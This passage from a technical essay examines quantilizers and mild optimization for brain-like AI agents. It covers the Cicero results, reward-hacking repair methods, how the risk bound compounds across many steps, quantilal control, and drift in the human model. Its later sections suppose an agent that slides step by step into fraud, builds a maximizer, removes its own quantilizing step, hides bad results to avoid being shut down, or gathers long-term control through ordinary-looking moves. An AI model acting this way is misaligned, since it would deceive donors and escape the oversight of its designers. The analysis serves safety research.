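Later the same year, Meta's Cicero added conversation to this kind of planning. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used a similar penalty to train simulated drivers from 30 minutes of imperfect human driving. The simulated drivers reached their destinations 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time.

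These results count against the claim that an agent tied to a human model can only be about as good as the people it learned from. Many small improvements on plausible human moves were enough to beat nearly everybody in the tournament, and Kosoy expects small improvements to add up in the same way in short-term quantilization. But in Diplomacy, strong moves are often ones that people might consider. That may not be true of research, where Byrnes doubts that the best ideas would appear in a forecast of human behavior.

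The tournament is much weaker evidence about safety. The score in Diplomacy is what the designers wanted, so there was no gap between the score and their goal for the search to exploit. The penalty on KL divergence caps the probability ratio only because the score is bounded. For scores between 0 and 1, the formula gives a cap of e^(1/λ), which is already about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Anchoring to human play also doesn't exclude the unpleasant things human players do. In a 2023 survey of AI deception, Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued that Cicero had planned betrayals of its allies, although Meta had tried to make it honest.

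These agents used a separate network, trained on recorded games, as their human model. They therefore resemble the proposal in how they select moves, but they did not have to find a human model inside a general world model.

### When the human reference is weak

Diplomacy players are skilled enough for their moves to be a useful starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead studied tasks where the reference policy was poor. In simulations, an agent set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlled self-driving cars on a highway or watered tomatoes in a small grid. The reference policies for the first three tasks imitated real decisions or a few human demonstrations. The fourth was a program that watered only some of the tomatoes.

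Each proxy utility rewarded a harmful shortcut. For example, the highway agent earned reward for high average speed, which an optimizer could raise by blocking the on-ramp so that no other cars could join the traffic. One rival method optimized the faulty reward while staying close to the reference policy. The researchers tried several measures of distance for this method and used the one that performed best, but found that the reference policy was too weak for any of them to work well.

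Their own method compares the agent with the reference policy instead of using the reference to limit the agent. A judge sees one run from the reference policy and one from an agent that optimizes the current reward, then picks the better run. The method uses that choice to correct the reward, trains the agent again, and repeats. The resulting agents outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, and the method still matched or beat its rivals when the reference was a randomly initialized policy. However, the judges were simulated from the true reward, so they were more reliable than people are likely to be, and the main results average only three training runs per method.

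A charity could use a brain-like agent's human model in the same way, by comparing the campaign the model predicts a human fundraiser would run with the agent's own campaign, and correcting the score when the agent's was worse. The agent could then go well beyond ordinary fundraising. But it would again be maximizing a score without the cost bound, so it would be safe only if the comparisons revealed every serious fault.

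*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes the same tension between staying near a safe reference and improving on it. The paper's agent first learns from experience without reward hacking. When a later experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent predicts how it would behave if it learned from that experience and if it ignored it. It learns from the experience only if it judges, using its current values, that the resulting behavior would be at least as good as its behavior if it ignored the experience.

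The method was tested in four small grid worlds and three simulated control tasks with false rewards added. Ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. In the control tasks, the agent's initial experience came from random actions. The agent that kept learning after that performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, and much better than a policy that stopped learning at that point. The method depends on the agent's first values being sound, so for a brain-like agent it would move the difficulty from choosing q to choosing what the agent learns first.

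## Repeated choices and the building of maximizers

Most of the calculations so far are for a quantilizer that makes a single choice. A brain-like agent chooses continually, and some of its choices could create other agents that act on their own. Many mild selections might add up to a strong one, and a single selection might pick a plan to build a maximizer.

### How the bound weakens over a sequence

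Suppose an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, and write h_t for everything that happened before step t. The limit on the probability ratio holds at every step. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the limits multiply too:

P(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ [γ(a₁ | h₁)/q] × … × [γ(a_T | h_T)/q] = γ(a₁, …, a_T) / q^T

If the agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the agent instead draws complete ten-step plans and quantilizes once with the same q, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely.

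An agent can reach the larger limit without doing anything unusual at any one step. Suppose that in any week, one fundraiser in ten describes a crisis a little more dramatically than the week before, and that these letters always raise the most money. The chance that a person would do this ten weeks in a row is about one in ten billion. An agent that quantilizes each week with q = 0.1 does it every time, and by the tenth letter it may be raising money for a disaster that never happened.

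The factor of ten billion applies to harm that comes from a particular combination of steps. If each week's letter does its own damage, whatever the earlier letters said, the expected hidden harm adds up instead of multiplying, and ten weeks of quantilizing cause at most ten times as much as ten weeks of human work. Taylor analyzed a case like this, in which the agent plays a series of independent games.

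Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the bound tight, but it achieves less as the task gets longer. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the charity example suggests one reason. If weekly income again follows a bell curve with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000, and the weeks are independent, good and bad weeks partly cancel out, so even the best tenth of ten-week plans are not much better than average.

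| Method | Average raised in ten weeks | Most that any ten-week sequence's probability can grow | Weekly plans generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | $50,000 | 1 time | 10 |
| Ten weekly choices, q = 0.79 | $57,200 | 10 times | 13 |
| One choice of a whole plan, q = 0.1 | $61,100 | 10 times | 100 |
| Ten weekly choices, q = 0.1 | $85,100 | 10 billion times | 100 |
| One choice of a whole plan, q = 1 in 26 million | $85,100 | 26 million times | 260 million |

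For the same income, choosing whole plans is safer than choosing weekly, but the last row shows how much computation that can take. The cap also applies to good results. If people working alone have a one in a million chance of bringing about some excellent long-term outcome, a single choice with q = 0.1 can't raise that chance above one in 100,000.

### Quantilizing every thought

A brain-like agent selects thoughts as well as actions. At Byrnes's estimate of five thoughts a second, if each thought were quantilized with q = 0.1, the limit would be a factor of 100,000 after one second and 10³⁰⁰ after a minute, which is too loose to offer useful protection.

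The designers could set a limit for the whole hour instead. To hold the total factor to 100 over the hour's 18,000 thoughts, they would need q = 0.99974 for each thought, so the agent would discard only about one candidate in 3,900. It would think almost exactly like the person it was imitating. If Byrnes is right that new ideas come from a purposeful search over thoughts, this agent would find few that the person wouldn't also find.

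The agent would make better use of the same allowance by imagining a hundred complete hours of human thinking and keeping the most productive one. But it would then be choosing among finished lines of thought, and could not steer each one as it developed.

### Human-like steps toward an inhuman goal

In one online discussion, a commenter accepted that quantilizing is safe when it amounts to imitating a slightly lucky person, but warned that stronger optimization could produce an unaligned intelligence that acts on the world by picking whichever human-like behaviors serve its purposes. The commenter added that it might not take much optimization if the agent quantilizes step by step.

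This depends on what the score measures at each step. Suppose the charity's agent ranks its weekly plans by how much money it expects to control in ten years. Each week it picks something a fundraiser might well do, such as moving a donor list to a new database or persuading a trustee to retire. Someone reviewing the weeks one at a time would see ordinary work, but all of these choices serve the same ten-year goal, which no fundraiser has.

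The same commenter passed on Kosoy's reply, which is that her timeline-driven protocol avoids the problem because it relies on the person to estimate how well things are going, so the AI has no ten-year score of its own. The risks also add instead of multiplying, because the person gives a new estimate of the danger at the start of each short stretch of work. If her chance of failing in stretch t is δ_t, the chance that something corrupts the process at any point is at most

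δ₁/q + δ₂/q + … + δ_T/q

This is a good answer as long as her estimates stay sound. But after several selections, she will be in a position she would seldom have reached alone, and she may judge its dangers less well. In the example of the increasingly dramatic letters, the protocol relies on the director to see that the latest appeal is close to fraud, so it won't stop the agent if she has grown used to the exaggeration and reports that all is well.

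### Quantilal control

Kosoy's quantilal control is a mathematical treatment of action sequences in finite Markov decision processes, which consist of a fixed list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of moving from one state to another. It limits how much more time the agent spends in any state than a person would, rather than how likely a sequence of actions can become.

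It assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, one for each moment spent in a state, and that each penalty depends only on the state. Nobody knows the penalties, but the person's average penalty is at most 1 in some unit. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that an agent following policy π spends in state s, with later moments counting for less, and let Z_σ(s) be the person's share. The worst possible penalty function then puts the whole penalty on the state that the agent overuses most. The best policy against it maximizes

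E[R] − η · max_s [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)]

where E[R] is the agent's average reward and η converts penalties into reward. If people spend one ten-thousandth of their time running fake appeals and the agent keeps this ratio to 100, it runs them at most 1% of the time, however many steps it took to get there. The slide into fraud over ten weeks no longer gets around the limit, provided that the list of states distinguishes the tenth letter from the first.

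Kosoy proves that the agent never needs to remember how it reached its current state. If the weight on future moments shrinks by a fixed proportion each step, the agent can also use the same rule at all times. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy generally has to randomize. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find such a policy exactly, still in polynomial time, using linear programming, a standard method of maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time φ(s,a) that the agent spends in state s taking action a. These shares must be consistent with how the environment moves between states, be zero wherever the person never goes, and respect the worst-case penalty for every other state. In each state, the agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to its share.

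A brain-like agent doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody could turn its unlabeled world model into a list of states. A list detailed enough to record what each donor had been told would be astronomically long, so running in polynomial time would help much less. The method also requires estimating how much of the time a person spends in rare states, where the human model is least reliable. Kosoy planned to extend the work to unknown environments, to states the agent can't fully observe, and to a reference policy that the agent learns from an advisor as it goes. For now, designers might use a rough version that tracks a few broad conditions, such as how much money the agent controls, and compares the agent's time in each with a person's. This would protect only against harms that show up in those conditions.

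### When a quantilizer builds a maximizer

The objection began with satisficers, which accept any plan above some threshold. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper acknowledges that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. In an example from Yudkowsky's writing on mild optimization, an AI must make it at least 95% likely that one car gets painted pink. A plan to build a second AI that pushes the probability to 99.999999% meets that requirement. He calls satisficing reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of remaining a satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it can also approve of becoming a maximizer. Limiting the agent's effort might not help either, since building a powerful AI to do the work could take less effort than doing it directly.

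A quantilizer has some protection, because it can choose only plans that the base distribution makes likely enough. Let p be the probability that the human model gives to building a maximizer. If these plans rank at the top, the agent chooses one of them with probability

min(1, p/q)

It is certain to build a maximizer once p reaches q. If the plans rank below the top fraction, it never builds one.

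The plans rank high only if the agent expects them to work. A fundraiser who tries to write a superintelligent program will almost certainly fail, and an agent that predicts this will rank her plan near the bottom. So p should include only plans that would succeed. Still, p could be fairly large if powerful AI agents were for sale, since she could buy one and tell it to raise as much money as possible. The following values of p are invented.

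| Person modeled | p | Chance with q = 0.1 | Chance with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, no AI agents for sale | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Fundraiser, AI agents for sale | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| AI researcher | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 100% |

These chances are per decision, and building a maximizer even once may cause lasting harm. Even in the safest case, an agent with q = 0.01 that made 1,000 decisions a day would have about a 3.6% chance of building one within a year. An imitator making as many decisions would have about a 0.04% chance.

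Quantilizing each step separately makes this worse. If building a maximizer takes four steps, each of which people take 1% of the time, a person would complete all four once in 100 million attempts. An agent that quantilized each step with q = 0.01 and ranked each one highest would complete all four every time.

### Modeling an AI researcher

AI researchers train programs to maximize a score as part of their ordinary work. Most are harmless because they play small games or are too weak to do damage. The danger comes from powerful maximizers with faulty goals, and how often researchers would build one would depend on where they worked and how close their field was to being able to do so. The value of p could therefore be highest for AI research, the job that Byrnes and Kosoy most want a safe AI to do.

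Carey's view of a prompt as a form of selection suggests how large the effect can be. If one worker in 10,000 is an AI researcher, asking the human model for an AI researcher can make a plan up to 10,000 times as likely as it is among workers in general. A plan's probability could rise from one in a million to one in 100 before the agent had ranked any plans.

Designers could tell the agent to reject any plan that creates an optimizer, but they would first have to define "optimizer". Yudkowsky points out that even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a chosen state, and that an AI's reasoning has many steps where picking the best option is as easy as picking a good one at random. A rule against building any AI would be too broad, since he would let a mild optimizer build other mild optimizers. Choosing a more careful researcher to imitate might work better, if the human model accurately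 predicts how careful researchers behave when they could build a dangerous system.

The agent might also remove its own quantilizing step. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) described the general problem as designing alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if given the option. They noted that such problems were not obviously present in the language models of the time, so people disagreed about whether anyone would have to solve them. In their account of how the problems might emerge in later models, the two risk factors are a tendency to step back and reconsider priorities, and unstable preferences.

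For a quantilizer that models fundraisers, the base distribution also gives some protection here, because fundraisers don't edit the source code of AI systems. It gives less protection if the quantilizer models AI researchers, who edit such code every day. If the agent quantilizes only its outward actions, its thinking can still favor removing the restriction, so the protection depends on the agent being unable to change the sampling step.

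### Does a quantilizer seek power?

Many goals are easier to achieve with more money, more options and no risk of being switched off. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of situations most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids deactivation. He then extends the theorems from optimal agents to a wide class of "retargetable" agents, for which changing a setting such as the goal can redirect behavior toward different outcomes. This class includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability.

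For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. The agent is switched off in one and stays on in the other three. A goal ranks the outcomes from best to worst, so there are 24 possible goals.

| q | Goals for which staying on is likelier | Goals with equal chances | Goals for which being switched off is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Relaxing q from 0.25 to 0.5 doesn't remove the tendency to stay on. Averaged over the 24 goals, the agent stays on 75% of the time in both rows, the same as if it picked an outcome at random. In this example, the tendency comes from a base distribution that gives all outcomes equal probability when most of them involve staying on.

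A human base distribution isn't uniform, so this result doesn't apply to it. If people would seize control of an institution once in a million times, a single choice with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, whatever the goal and however many ways there are to seize control.

However, milder forms of power-seeking are common in people. Fundraisers build up reserves, look for influential friends and argue against closing their own projects. If 1% of them would hide a bad result to keep a project open, and hiding it ranks highest, an agent with q = 0.01 hides it every time. Designers who want an agent that accepts being switched off may therefore not want one that reacts to shutdown as an employee would to losing her job. Over many steps, these ordinary moves could also give an agent a degree of control that people almost never reach, as in the ten-year example.

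### Drift in the human model

A brain-like agent keeps learning, so its model of human behavior will come to reflect a world that its actions have changed. It may mistake some of its own letters for human work. People may also start writing like it, especially if its letters raise more money.

The first effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the designers release a series of versions of the agent, and a share w of each new version's records comes from the version before, mistaken for human work. The rest comes from real fundraisers, who commit fraud at a constant rate p₀. If fraud always ranks highest, the rate in the human model changes from p_t to

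p_{t+1} = (1 − w)p₀ + w · min(1, p_t/q)

The fraud rate levels off when w is smaller than q, but when w is larger than q it keeps growing until the agent commits fraud every time. The table uses the charity's usual figures of p₀ = 0.01% and q = 0.01.

| Version | Agent's fraud rate, w = 0.5% | Agent's fraud rate, w = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1% |
| Second | 1.5% | 11% |
| Third | 1.7% | 100% |
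| Long run | 2% | 100% |

Stricter selection therefore requires more accurate records. With q = 0.001, the growth would start if just over 0.1% of the records were the agent's work mistaken for human work.

Some designers might want a form of drift. For example, a suggestion in the comments on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is to keep training a model on its own outputs. If the target is, say, the top 5% of rewards so far, it rises as the outputs improve. This can favor false successes as easily as real ones, because the model receives only the recorded reward.

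Labeling the agent's letters would deal with the first effect, and Kosoy's shared keyboard can do this automatically because it records who typed what. Labeling can't deal with the second effect, because if fundraisers copy the agent's exaggerations, a forecast that includes them is correct. The cost bound still holds, but it now limits the agent's expected cost to a multiple of a human average that the agent has made worse.

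The designers could instead freeze a copy of the human model before the agent starts work. A keystroke predictor would be fairly easy to freeze, but a predictor that reads the agent's world model would stop working properly as the patterns in that model changed. A frozen copy would also lack information about new laws, new kinds of fraud or donors who had since died. Updating it only from people who had never worked with the agent would avoid both problems, though such people would become harder to find as more charities used the agent.
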